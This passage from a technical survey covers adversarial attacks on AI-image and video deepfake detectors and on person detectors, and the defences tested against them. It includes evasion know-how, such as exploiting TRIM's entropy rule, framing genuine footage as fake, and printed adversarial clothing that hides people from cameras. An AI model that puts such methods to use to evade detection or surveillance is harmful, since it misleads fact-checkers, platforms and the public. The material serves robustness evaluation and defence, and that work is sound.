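Even so, its AUROC fell from 0.84 on unaltered images to 0.36 under this attack, and to 0.00 at all three budgets when the attacker had its weights.

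The results for single surrogates suggest that LaDeDa's advantage came from being unlike the other detectors. At 16/255, images computed against a CLIP-based detector removed 28–32% of LaDeDa's AUROC, while images computed against either of the two ResNet-50 detectors removed 57–59%. A single suitable surrogate therefore did slightly more damage than the ensemble of six, probably because the ensemble also had to fool three CLIP-based detectors. Images computed against LaDeDa also transferred poorly, removing at most 18.5% of any other detector's AUROC.

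*Nearly Solved?* (2024) had predicted that LaDeDa's design would make it sensitive to changes in individual pixels. Each patch contains only 243 values, and the image's score is the average across patches. An attacker can therefore lower the score patch by patch, without keeping distant parts of the picture consistent. DTS-Det relates textures across the whole image, which may make such an attack harder, but nobody has published a white-box attack to test this.

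### Texture and shape in object recognition

The belief that reliance on texture is a weakness comes mainly from research on object classifiers. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made test pictures whose shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People usually call this picture a cat, while CNNs trained on ImageNet usually classify it as an elephant. A model's shape bias is the percentage of its classifications that match the shape, counting only those that match either the shape or the texture.

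Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, measured how this bias changes with adversarial training. Averaged over three architectures, shape bias rose from about 25% to 67%. The table shows more of their results for ResNet-50.

| ResNet-50 | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Shape bias | 22.2% | 70.4% |
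| Accuracy on ImageNet | 76.1% | 57.9% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 0.4% | 36.1% |
| Accuracy on shuffled squares | 58.0% | 34.5% |
| Accuracy on silhouettes | 4.0% | 22.3% |

The last two rows use only images that both networks classified correctly before the change. Shuffling squares of an image destroys the shape of an object but keeps much of its texture, and a silhouette does the reverse.

Part of the explanation is that in AlexNet, one of the three networks, adversarial training made the first layer's filters smoother, so they removed pixel-level noise before later layers could respond to it. But the adversarially trained networks also had more internal units that respond to textures and colours, and fewer that respond to whole objects, so an overall shape bias doesn't mean that a network has stopped using texture. The experiment shows that adversarial training increases shape bias, but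 not that a model with more shape bias is harder to attack.

CNNs don't have to be biased towards texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that when an image's shape and texture conflict, CNNs can learn to classify it by shape at least as easily as by texture. The bias came mostly from the training data and how it was augmented. Random cropping increased texture bias, while noise, blur and colour distortion reduced it. Combining all three with less severe cropping and longer training raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 62.2%, but lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 71.1%.

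Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, question the conflict test because it forces a choice between two cues. They suppressed shape, texture and colour separately and found that CNNs rely mostly on local shape. Models for everyday pictures relied most on shape, but models for medical images relied most on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images relied more strongly on texture.

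On the other side, Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, argue that texture explains many confident mistakes on real photographs. In a collection of natural photographs that models confidently misclassify, they concluded that over 90% have a texture that doesn't fit the correct class. But their method infers a photograph's texture by comparing the model's class scores with its scores on pure texture images, so a photograph that the model mistakes for a honeycomb will tend to get the texture that the model associates with honeycombs. Part of the result therefore follows from the method. When people chose from four textures, they agreed with the method in 61% of cases.

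### How quickly texture disappears

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) measured how fast texture and shape disappear as a perturbation grows. It used an unusual attack that makes large changes to an image while keeping the model's answer correct. Borji measured texture by comparing statistics on how often pairs of grey levels occur next to each other in the original and altered images, and shape by comparing the edges in the two images. For both measures, 1 means no change.

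Borji limited the perturbation by Euclidean distance. Converting that distance to a typical change per pixel value, across the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, makes the results easier to compare with RAID's budgets.

| Euclidean distance | Typical change per value | Texture similarity | Edge similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 5/255 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| 2.5 | about 12/255 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| 5 | about 23/255 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
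| 8 | about 37/255 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| 16 | about 74/255 | 0.00 | 0.31 |

Texture similarity fell to zero under perturbations within RAID's range, while about half of the edge similarity remained. The same happened with a vision transformer and with larger images.

The measurement doesn't establish that attackers can easily control texture, because destroying a statistic is easier than giving it a chosen value. Borji also didn't report texture similarity under random noise of the same size, which might destroy the statistics just as quickly. The result also depends on the texture measure. One based on Gram matrices (tables of how strongly pairs of features occur together) stayed near 1 throughout, though Borji considers it uninformative because overall colour dominates it.

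Some detectors use Gram matrices, though they compute them on a network's internal features. In *Tex-ViT*, Dagar and Vishwakarma (2024) feed these matrices into a detector for manipulated faces. They cite the vulnerability of CNNs to adversarial attacks as a motivation, but their robustness tests cover blurring, compression and noise.

### What carries over to AI-image detection

For an object classifier, texture is often a shortcut. A classifier that relies on skin texture will mislabel a cat with elephant skin. An AI-image detector has to judge how an image was made. A generated cat and a photographed cat can have the same outline, so fine texture may be the main difference between them. For a detector, the shortcut can be the image's content, as with the fantasy landscapes.

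Training an AI-image detector to prefer shape could therefore remove much of the evidence it needs. The smoother filters that Chen and colleagues observed would be a particular problem, because a filter that blocks pixel-level noise may also block a generator's traces. Burgert and colleagues found that models for satellite and aerial images rely more on texture, which also fits the idea that the most useful features depend on the task.

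The vulnerability of fine detail does carry over. Texture can distinguish real images from generated ones and still be easy to change. Researchers who study adversarial examples call such features non-robust, and LaDeDa's AUROC of 0.00 is what one would expect from a detector that depends on them. The CLIP-based detectors in RAID also failed almost completely when the attacker had their weights, so semantic features don't protect a detector either. An attacker can change how CLIP represents a picture without changing what a person sees in it.

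### An experiment that could settle the claim

To find out whether texture makes a detector harder to fool, a tester would have to vary the features and keep everything else as similar as possible. This would take four detectors of similar size, trained on the same images:

- a texture detector whose classifier receives only the texture trace;
- a content detector that receives only the coarse version of the image, which DTS-Det discards;
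- the full DTS-Det;
- a control version of DTS-Det that computes its attention bias from the coarse version.

The tester would then attack each detector using that detector's weights. This should be straightforward for DTS-Det because the wavelet transform, the variance formula and the networks all have usable gradients, so PGD can run through the whole system. The attack also has to include the step that resizes each image to 384 × 384 pixels, since RAID's smaller images get smoother when DTS-Det enlarges them. If an attack on the final score stalls, the tester can add separate loss terms for DINOv3 and SigLIP2.

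The perturbation budgets should start at 1/255. At 8/255, white-box attacks reduced all seven RAID detectors to an AUROC of 0.03 or lower, so any difference between feature types would show only at smaller budgets. At each budget, the tester should report the AUROC and the share of fakes caught at a 5% false positive rate, once with only the fakes altered and once with both classes altered.

If an attacker needs a clearly larger budget to fool the texture detector than the content detector, the claim is right. The toy calculation predicts the opposite. If DTS-Det does no better than its control version, its advantage comes from the extra network or the attention mechanism rather than from texture.

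A second round of attacks should use surrogates that also rely on texture, such as NPR, LaDeDa and a copy of DTS-Det trained on different images. RAID's ensemble contains only one detector built around local texture, so DTS-Det has mostly been tested against attacks made with detectors unlike it. If attacks made with texture detectors transfer to DTS-Det as well as attacks transfer among CLIP-based detectors, the resistance it showed on RAID will disappear once texture detectors are common enough for attackers to use as surrogates.

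The tester can also adapt Geirhos's conflicting pictures by swapping the fine detail of a photograph and a generated picture. A detector that relies on fine detail will then classify the generated picture as real and the photograph as generated. If DTS-Det instead follows the coarse content, it relies less on texture than its developers believe, and its scores under attack are weak evidence of whether texture is robust.

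## Choosing a defence for an AI-image detector and measuring what survives

Texture detectors and CLIP-based detectors both fail once the attacker has their weights, so a robust detector needs an added defence. The developer can train on attacked images, start from features that barely change under attack, add a step that detects altered images, or look for a mathematical guarantee of robustness. Papers on all four approaches use the phrase "withstanding adaptive attacks", or something like it, for three quite different claims.

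### Three meanings of "defeated"

The modest claim for a defence is that attacks still succeed but need a larger change to the image or more computing time. For example, fooling the dropout detector that Carlini and Wagner attacked took a change about five times as large as fooling the undefended model. Requiring a larger change helps the defender because a forger wants to preserve the picture's quality. Requiring more computing time helps much less, since the forger can wait or rent more hardware.

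A developer may instead claim that the detector keeps part of its performance within a stated perturbation budget, against the strongest attacks tried so far. *Data Provenance for Image Auto-Regressive Generation* (2026) tests whether an image came from a particular generator that builds pictures from a fixed set of codebook entries. Under an adaptive attack at 2/255 that pushes an image's features away from those entries, the detection rate was about 50% on two datasets. That rate is an upper limit on worst-case performance, because a better attack could lower it.

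The third claim is a proof that no change to the image within a set limit can alter the detector's answer. This includes attacks within that limit that nobody has invented yet.

DTS-Det makes none of these claims, because *Ghosts Beneath Textures* excludes fully adaptive attacks from its scope.

### Adversarial training that ends in guessing

Adversarial training is the standard way to make image classifiers robust. As a formula, it trains the model against the worst change that PGD can find for each image:

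min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ],

where θ stands for the model's weights. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free*, tried three versions of this on four detectors and two image collections. The table shows accuracy on one collection, which pairs photographs with images from ProGAN. All attacks had a budget of 8/255. CNNSpot is a CNN, and TRADES is a version of adversarial training that also penalises differences between the answers for clean and attacked images.

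| Detector and training | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot, ordinary | 99.9% | 0% | 0% |
| CNNSpot, adversarial | 50.6% | 49.9% | 44.2% |
| UnivFD, ordinary | 98.8% | 0% | 0% |
| UnivFD, adversarial | 69.6% | 0% | 0% |
| UnivFD, TRADES | 95.5% | 0% | 0.1% |

CNNSpot scores 49.9% under PGD, rather than 0%, because it has stopped distinguishing real images from fake ones. It gives nearly every image the same answer, so an attack can do little to lower its accuracy. Training it at a budget of only 1/255 didn't help, and its accuracy on clean images was still 50.8%.

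Zhang and colleagues' results include two kinds of failure, although they describe the collapse as universal. CNNSpot learned nothing, while UnivFD with TRADES still recognised clean images but gained almost no resistance to PGD.

They explain the collapse with mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let Y be the label (real or fake), Z the detector's features for a clean image, and ΔZ the shift that the attack causes. Adversarial training tries to keep the attacked features, Z + ΔZ, informative about the label, and Zhang and colleagues split this information into two parts:

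I(Z + ΔZ; Y) ≈ I(Z; Y) + I(ΔZ; Y | Z).

They tracked both parts while training a ResNet-50 to tell real images from fake ones and, separately, dogs from cats. The second part stayed low on both tasks. The first part stayed around zero for real-or-fake detection, but not for dogs versus cats, where training succeeded. They conclude that the pressure to resist attacks destroys the information in the clean features, and that this is a fundamental limit of adversarial training for AI-image detection.

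The measurement supports less than that. They estimate I(Z; Y) as the uncertainty in the label minus the training loss. With equal numbers of real and fake images, the uncertainty is ln 2, about 0.69, which is also the loss of a detector that guesses. So the estimate is zero whenever training gets stuck at guessing, and the curve shows the collapse but doesn't explain it. They estimate the second part as the clean loss minus the attacked loss. This is negative whenever the attack raises the loss, but true conditional mutual information is never negative.

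Small perturbations moved a ResNet-50's features much further when it was classifying images as real or fake than when it was classifying dogs and cats. This fits the idea that signs of AI generation are faint compared with the perturbations an attacker can add.

Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in detectors that measure reconstruction error. For DIRE, which compares an image with a copy rebuilt by a diffusion model, the attack shifted the features by about 0.9 times their original size. After adversarial training, DIRE's accuracy under attack was 0–3.4%. The relative shift was smaller for LaRE², which measures the error in the compressed latent, and adversarial training partly worked. LaRE²'s accuracy under attack was then 90.3% on Flux images but only 23.1–38.5% on images from three other generators.

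Cleaning the image before scoring it did no better. Jiang and colleagues used diffusion purification with the matching generator. Accuracy on attacked images stayed near 50% in most settings, and accuracy on unaltered images dropped to between 51.1% and 62.8%, depending on the detector. Purification removes the small errors these detectors look for.

### Starting from robust features

If the collapse comes from learning to use faint evidence and to resist attacks at the same time, a developer could train for each separately. Mavali and colleagues did this with RobustCLIP, a version of CLIP that other researchers had already trained to give nearly the same features for an image before and after an attack. That training doesn't use real-or-fake labels, so it can't collapse the way CNNSpot did.

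R2 and R4 are versions of UnivFD that replace the ordinary CLIP model with a frozen RobustCLIP model. Only the final linear layer was trained, on clean images. RobustCLIP itself was trained against changes of 2/255 for R2 and 4/255 for R4. The table gives AUROC for attacks at 8/255.

| Test | UnivFD | R2 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.914 | 0.883 | 0.844 |
| PGD | 0.001 | 0.723 | 0.765 |
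| Ensemble | 0.000 | 0.758 | 0.781 |
| Diverse Input | 0.001 | 0.605 | 0.722 |
| Diverse Input, then medium processing | 0.060 | 0.757 | 0.772 |

(For Diverse Input without processing, the paper's text gives 0.689 and 0.757 instead.)

R4's AUROC is 0.07 lower on clean images but more than 0.7 higher under every one of these attacks. But the attacks were probably not adaptive. Mavali and colleagues say they tested the defended detectors against the same attacks as before, assuming an attacker with no access to the target, and they don't mention recomputing any attack on the defended detectors. The surrogates all used ordinary features, so the attacks may have failed against RobustCLIP for the same reason that attacks on CNNs fail against CLIP-based detectors.

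Zhang and colleagues found much lower accuracy when they ran PGD and AutoAttack on the same design. Under PGD at 8/255, accuracy was 3.4% on the ProGAN collection and about 11% on the other collection. Under AutoAttack, it was 2–8%. The R2 and R4 versions have the same clean accuracy on both collections, 80.96% and 79.8%, and almost the same accuracy under attack. Two different models rarely match so closely, so the test may have used the same weights for both.

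### An independent attack with full knowledge

In *CivicBench*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) attacked these detectors again, this time with full knowledge of each one. CivicBench contains videos rather than still images, with 10,800 generated clips of invented politicians and 2,632 real clips of speeches, briefings, legislatures and protests. They trained the detectors on a general video collection and set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of CivicBench's real clips.

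The attacks were PGD with 100 steps, APGD with five restarts, and Square Attack. An attack counted as successful only if the saved file, with whole-number pixel values, still fooled the detector. For each clip, the attack that succeeded with the smallest perturbation budget was kept.

They also ran both evasion attacks, which hide a fake, and framing attacks, which make a detector flag genuine footage. The table includes UnivFD, the defence from *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors*, and Tau-Anchor, which Cakiroglu and colleagues built themselves.

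| Detector | Fakes flagged, no attack | Evasion, 1/255 | Evasion, 2/255 | Evasion, 4/255 | Real clips flagged after framing, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 36% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| R2 | 38% | 24% | 16% | 14% | 88% |
| R4 | 39% | 34% | 29% | 24% | 62% |
| *On Improving Robustness* | 23% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Tau-Anchor | 78% | 73% | 67% | 59% | 22% |

The evasion figures for R2 and R4 are upper limits. Even so, robust features help. UnivFD loses all its detections at 1/255, while at 4/255 R4 still flags three-fifths of the AI images it originally caught. Together with Zhang and colleagues' test, these results suggest that robust features help at budgets close to those used in training the CLIP model, but that the benefit is mostly gone by 8/255. Mavali and colleagues' 0.765 therefore applies to an attacker who hasn't adapted to the new features. RobustCLIP is a public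 model, so adapting is easy.

The framing column matters as much as the evasion columns. At 4/255, an attacker could make R2 flag 88% of genuine clips. Someone could exploit this weakness to dismiss real footage as fake, and a test of evasion alone would not reveal it.

### A defence that relied on an overlooked statistic

*On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* instead trains its detector without attacked images. The detector measures high-order statistics of an image's frequencies, such as kurtosis (how heavy the tails of a distribution are), along with the noise left after removing the image's content. The reasoning is that existing attacks tend to overlook these statistics. The abstract reports 97.15% accuracy under attack.

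In the test where the attacker had full knowledge of the defence, it flagged every fake in one general video collection before the attack and none after a change of 2/255. Cakiroglu and colleagues had to retrain the defence for video, and its scores changed with the model of graphics card, so its weak result on unattacked political clips may not fairly reflect its accuracy. The move to video is less likely to explain the fall from 100% to zero.

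### Adversarial training that did not collapse

Tau-Anchor uses adversarial training on real-or-fake labels, the same method that left CNNSpot performing no better than chance. The main difference is that Tau-Anchor starts from Δ-CLIP, a large CLIP model pretrained on attacked images, and a linear classifier that already works on Δ-CLIP's features. Training then adjusts only the classifier and the last four blocks of the model, with a penalty that keeps the new features close to the old ones.

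Each training step attacks both fake and real clips. The attack starts at a random point within 4/255 of the original clip and takes a single step of 2/255. An extra loss term pushes the scores of attacked fakes further above the detector's threshold, estimated as the score that 5% of real training clips exceed.

Cakiroglu and colleagues compared versions of the detector on a smaller matched sample. A linear layer on Δ-CLIP, without any fine-tuning, flagged only 18% of unattacked fakes. After ordinary adversarial training from the same starting point, the detector flagged 75% of unattacked fakes and 55% of fakes attacked at 4/255. Tau-Anchor, which adds the extra loss term, flagged 78% and 59% respectively. Most of the gain therefore came from combining a robust starting model with adversarial training, and the new loss term added a little. The collapse that Zhang and colleagues saw is therefore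 not inevitable in real-or-fake detection.

Tau-Anchor's developers also designed its tests, so the results call for the same caution as those of any other defence. They did check whether their attacks were too weak. On 196 fakes, APGD and Square Attack succeeded once at 2/255 where PGD had failed. On the general collections, running PGD for 1,000 steps produced no new evasions at 4/255. The results may not carry over to still images, because the detector averages features over 11 frames of each clip.

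### Margin and reach

Cakiroglu and colleagues also offer a simple way to measure what a defence changes. The margin of a flagged fake is how far its score lies above the threshold. The reach of an attack is how far the attack can push that score towards the threshold within a given budget. The fake stays flagged exactly when

margin ≥ reach.

For detectors built on Δ-CLIP, reach grew almost in proportion to the budget, by a factor of 3.8–4.4 between 1/255 and 4/255. Dividing a clip's margin by its reach at 1/255 therefore gives a rough "break budget" in units of 1/255. A fake with a margin of 0.6 and a reach of 0.1 at 1/255 should survive up to about 6/255. One attack at 1/255 predicted the share of clips that changed label at 4/255 to within 11 percentage points.

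The median break budget was 5.3–8.4 levels for the Δ-CLIP detectors. For STREAM, an undefended detector that reads the compressed video stream, it was 0.08 levels, less than the smallest possible change to a pixel value. The extra loss term in Tau-Anchor hardly changed the median but raised the break budget for the weakest tenth of fakes from 1.9 to 3.0 levels, an improvement that an average score can hide.

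PGD finds only one damaging change, so the measured reach may be too small and the break budget too large. The tester should run the checks for weak attacks before trusting a break budget.

### The price when nobody attacks

A robust detector usually catches fewer unattacked fakes. In Mavali and colleagues' test, at a 5% false alarm rate, UnivFD caught 65.9% of unattacked fakes, R2 62.4% and R4 54.4%. Under the Diverse Input attack, they caught 0%, 16.9% and 29.7%.

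A developer can calculate how common attacks must be before R2 or R4 catches more fakes than ordinary UnivFD. If a is the share of fakes that carry the perturbation, UnivFD catches 0.659 × (1 − a) of all fakes and R4 catches 0.544 × (1 − a) + 0.297 × a. The two are equal at a ≈ 0.28, and the same calculation for R2 gives about 0.17. Ordinary UnivFD catches the most if fewer than about a sixth of fakes carry an attack.

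The estimate is rough because Mavali and colleagues also altered the real images, so the threshold behind each 5% changes with the attack. An attack computed directly on R2 or R4 would also raise the break-even point. But the calculation shows why a fact-checker who receives a few deliberately planted pictures and a platform that screens millions of casual uploads may reasonably choose different detectors.

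### TRIM: flagging an attack and reversing the answer

After adversarial training failed, Zhang and colleagues tried to exploit the large feature shifts that attacks cause. Their defence, TRIM, leaves the detector's weights alone and adds two checks to its answer:

1. Compute the entropy of the detector's answer, which is near 0 when the detector is certain and 0.69 when it is undecided. If the entropy lies outside a preset range, reverse the answer from "real" to "fake" or the other way round, and stop.
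2. Otherwise, make a "denoised" copy by blurring, cropping and flipping the image, and score it. If the two scores differ too much, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, reverse the answer. If they don't, keep it.

Reversing works only because there are two classes. If an attack has fooled the detector, the opposite answer must be right.

The entropy check targets extreme confidence, which here follows white-box attacks such as PGD, and near-indecision, which follows attacks that use only the detector's scores. Tramèr and colleagues avoided both of these unnatural states when they broke the defence in The Odds are Odd.

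TRIM averaged 92.0% accuracy on the ProGAN collection and 84.0% on the second collection across six attacks at 8/255 or under a Euclidean limit. The other defences in the study scored far lower. TRIM lowered accuracy on clean images by up to about ten points.

Some of those figures can't be worst-case accuracies. With TRIM, CNNSpot's accuracy on the second collection was 89.6% on clean images and 100% under PGD. Worst-case accuracy can't be higher than clean accuracy, because an attacker can always leave the images unchanged.

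Zhang and colleagues also ran two attacks that they call adaptive: PGD at 1/255, and Carlini and Wagner's attack set to stop as soon as it crosses the decision boundary. Both should produce moderate entropy. The attacks reduced the average accuracy of a defence that uses only the entropy check to 14–37%, depending on the detector and collection, while the full TRIM kept 58–91%.

Neither attack includes TRIM's checks in its loss or averages over the random processing. On the second collection, accuracy for the detector NPR was 99.4% under the boundary attack, again above the clean figure of 92.0%. Cakiroglu and colleagues attacked other defences but not TRIM.

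### How an attacker could use TRIM's rules

The published settings suggest that much better attacks are possible. For CNNSpot, the allowed entropy range is 10⁻¹⁵ to 0.1. Entropy is 0.1 when the detector is about 98% confident, so TRIM reverses every answer with lower confidence.

TRIM makes this detector easier to fool. Suppose the detector rates a fake 99.9% likely to be generated. Without TRIM, the attacker has to lower this below 50%. With TRIM, lowering it to 90% is enough, because the entropy is then 0.33, which is outside the range, and the first check changes the label from "fake" to "real". The second check never runs, so its randomness offers no protection.

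An attacker could also aim for a score inside the range by making the detector 99% confident that the fake is real. The second check compares this score with the score for the processed copy. At the published KL threshold of 1, the processed copy's score can fall to about 35% "real" before TRIM flags the image. A suitable loss would average over the random crops, as expectation over transformation does. For NPR and another detector, FreqNet, TRIM's only processing is a horizontal flip, which it always applies, so the attacker only has to fool the detector on two fixed versions of the image.

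These attacks follow from the algorithm but have not yet been run. They would take little effort to try, and until someone has run them, TRIM's accuracy figures shouldn't guide a choice of detector.

### RADAR: training the guard on adaptive attacks

TRIM corrects an existing detector. An older idea was to train a separate detector of adversarial inputs against attackers who know about it. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (Lapid, Dubin and Sipper, 2024) does this with RADAR, which protects ordinary classifiers of small images at a perturbation budget of 16/255.

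A change that helps an image fool the classifier can make it less likely to fool the guard, so the RADAR paper uses two attacks that balance these goals. At each step, Selective PGD targets only whichever model the image hasn't fooled yet. Orthogonal PGD removes the part of each step that would interfere with the other goal.

At first, the guards separated clean images from ordinary PGD images perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, but against the two adaptive attacks their average AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.13 and 0.12. Lapid and colleagues then trained the guards for 20 more rounds on images from adaptive attacks, and the average rose to 0.98 for both.

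That is a large improvement against those two attacks, but Tramèr's theorem gives a strong reason to doubt that it would hold in the worst case. One RADAR guard missed 0% of adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 at a 5% false positive rate, and a classifier of the same design misclassified 5.8% of clean images. By the theorem, these figures imply a slow classifier with at least 89% accuracy at 8/255, whereas the best model on RobustBench has 73.71%. Yet the classifier that RADAR protects has almost no robustness of its own.

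Lapid and colleagues found that after the new training, the attacker's loss levelled off at a high value after a few steps, which they read as a sign of resistance. A stuck search would produce the same pattern, and their tests didn't include feature matching or a transfer attack from a second copy of the guard.

### How randomized smoothing proves robustness

A proof of robustness doesn't depend on how strong the test attack was. Randomized smoothing is the proof method that scales best to large networks, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved the first tight guarantee for it. It works with any detector f. To score an image, the defender adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies, runs f on each, and takes the majority answer.

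Let p be the share of noisy copies that get the majority answer. The smoothed detector's answer then can't change for any perturbation whose Euclidean length is below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that cuts off a share p of a normal distribution. It is 0 at p = 0.5 and 2.33 at p = 0.99. The argument goes like this:

1. Changing the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ without changing its shape.
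2. The move does the most harm if the region where f gives the majority answer ends at a flat boundary that faces the direction of δ.
3. With such a boundary, a share p of the cloud lies on the safe side only if the centre of the cloud is σ · Φ⁻¹(p) away from it. The majority can't flip until the centre crosses.

The defender can't compute p exactly and has to use a cautious estimate from a sample. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the usual sample size as tens or hundreds of thousands of copies. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with up to 100,000 copies each takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours, or about 108 seconds per image. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the result instead, with a guarantee that holds with high probability.

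### What a certified radius means in pixels

Certificates of this kind limit Euclidean length, while the budgets in RAID limit the change to each value. The two scales are very different. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing all 196,608 values of a 256 × 256 colour image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length

√196,608 × 8/255 ≈ 443.4 × 0.0314 ≈ 13.9.

The certified radius has to reach 13.9 to cover every change allowed at 8/255. The table shows the largest radius that smoothing can certify at 99.9% confidence if all 100,000 noisy copies agree, which is about 3.81σ.

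| Noise, σ | Largest certified radius | Change in every value that it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.5/255 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.1/255 |
| 1.0 | 3.8 | 2.2/255 |
| 3.65 | 13.9 | 8/255 |

The last row needs noise with a standard deviation more than three times the full range from black to white, which would probably erase any trace of a generator. Even the second row needs noise of about 127 levels, yet it only covers changes barely larger than the smallest a file can store.

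A radius of 1 is still useful against attacks that change only part of an image, since it covers a change of one level in about 65,000 values, a third of the total. But white-box attacks that change every value by 1/255 already defeat undefended detectors, and a certificate with this radius doesn't guarantee protection against them.

More computing won't make a detector robust if the evidence it relies on is faint. In the toy case where a generator raises or lowers every value by one level, a half-level change to every value is enough to defeat a detector with its threshold halfway. That change has a length of 0.87, so any correct certificate for this detector has to be smaller than that, whatever the proof method.

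### Certificates close to AI-image detection

There appears to be no published certificate for a detector that separates generated images from photographs. The nearest results are for related tasks. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024), for example, certifies a detector of defects in product photographs. Its certified results depend heavily on the threshold, so it introduces a certified version of AUROC that combines many thresholds. It also reports that the noise level σ has to stay low, because strong noise hides the defects. A generator's traces are usually fainter than a scratch on a product, so a detector of generated images would probably need an even lower σ.

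A certificate can also be a poor guide to how a defence performs in practice. In *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) found that the settings that give large certificates differ greatly from those that stop practical attacks while preserving accuracy. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) still describes a notable gap between certified and measured robustness. Stopping today's attacks may therefore require a different noise level from obtaining a guarantee.

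Rounding errors can make a smoothing certificate wrong. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) constructs a classifier that exploits the way computers round noisy numbers. Smoothing certified the classifier's answer out to a radius of 1.26, but changing one input value by 0.82 produced the other answer. The paper also gives a fix that adds almost no computing time.

Simple proofs can also expose a fragile defence. Some video detectors read motion vectors, which a video file stores to show where each block of pixels came from in the previous frame. These detectors can look robust because PGD gets no gradient through the compression step. The encoder chooses each vector by finding the earlier block with the smallest average difference from the current one. If an attacker changes each value in both frames by at most ε, each average difference changes by at most 2ε,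 so the gap between the best block and the runner-up shrinks by at most 4ε. The attacker therefore can't change a vector whose gap is larger than 4ε.

Cakiroglu and colleagues measured median gaps of 0.15–0.34 levels. At a perturbation of 1/255, only 5–11% of blocks were guaranteed to keep their vectors. When they then searched for attacks through the real encoder, the share of political fakes that one such detector flagged fell from 11% to under 2%.

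The most practical certificate for a platform may be one for images it already knows. A perceptual hash is a short fingerprint that stays similar when an image changes slightly, so a platform can use it to compare uploads with registered images. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) applies randomized smoothing to this comparison and adds a faint perturbation to the registered image before publication, which increases the certified radius. The proof holds the registered image fixed and guarantees that no change to the upload within that radius can turn a match into a non-match. A fact-checker who has identified a fake could therefore recognise slightly altered copies with a guarantee, but an ordinary detector still has to catch the first copy.

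## Testing object detectors when part of the image can change without limit

Every perturbation budget so far has limited how far each pixel value may move. Someone who wants to hide from a security camera works under a different limit. They can't edit the image file, but they can hold up a printed board or wear a patterned shirt, and inside that area they can show the camera any colour that a printer can produce. Their budget is the size of the area. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, write the attack as

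x′ = M ⊙ A(P) + (1 − M) ⊙ x.

P is the printed pattern, and A scales, rotates and positions it to fit the scene. The mask M is 1 inside the attacker's area and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies values pixel by pixel. If the pattern changes a pixel on a plain coat from 120 to 250, the change of 130 is four times RAID's largest budget.

The same printed pattern has to work in every frame, so attackers usually optimise it over random positions, angles and lighting, a method called expectation over transformation.

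Researchers have studied these attacks mainly on object detectors. A forger trying to fool an AI-image detector has less use for a printed patch because they can edit the file directly, but the same questions about growing perturbation budgets and adaptive attacks apply to both kinds of detector.

The usual score for an object detector is average precision (AP), which averages precision (the share of the detector's boxes that are correct) over all levels of recall (the share of real objects it finds). A box typically counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together.

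### Enlarging a patch

*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* starts with a test of patch size, using feature norm clipping (FNC) as its example. FNC is a defence for CNN-based detectors that caps the unusually large responses adversarial patches tend to cause inside the network.

The researchers put a square patch on each person in a set of photographs. At the standard size, the patch's edge is 0.2 times the diagonal of the person's bounding box. If the box is 100 pixels wide and 300 pixels tall, the edge is about 63 pixels and the patch covers 13% of the box. Making the edge 1.5 times as long raises the coverage to 30%.

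At the standard patch size, a detector with FNC kept an AP above 53% against every patch, while the undefended detector's AP was 37%. As the patches grew, the FNC detector's AP stayed above 60% against patches computed on the undefended detector, but fell quickly against patches computed on the FNC detector. At 1.5 times the standard edge length, FNC gave no significant advantage over having no defence. Tests that used only standard-size patches, or larger patches computed without FNC, would not have revealed this failure.

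### Nine defences against printed clothes

Clothes can cover most of a person without attracting attention, whereas a very large board looks odd in a street. The researchers therefore optimised a pattern for a shirt and trousers on a 3D model of a person. During the optimisation, they rendered the model from different angles against photographs of real scenes, and shifted the pattern at random so that it would still work if the tailoring was slightly off.

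In this research, "texture" means the pattern the attacker prints. DTS-Det instead uses texture as evidence of how an image was made, so these results don't show whether that evidence is robust.

They tested nine defences on two object detectors. Most look for suspicious regions and remove or suppress them. LGS dampens areas where pixel values change sharply, Jedi finds areas with high entropy (unpredictable pixel values) and paints over them, and SAC and NAPGuard use trained networks to find patches. The table shows AP for five of the nine defences on Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector.

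| Defence | Random pattern | Pattern made against the undefended detector | Pattern made against this defence | Pattern made against three detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial training | 93.7% | 62.7% | 6.0% | 11.1% |
| FNC | 89.1% | 7.6% | 0.9% | 3.7% |
| LGS | 89.2% | 0.9% | not run | 1.2% |
| Jedi | 88.7% | 5.3% | not run | 17.2% |
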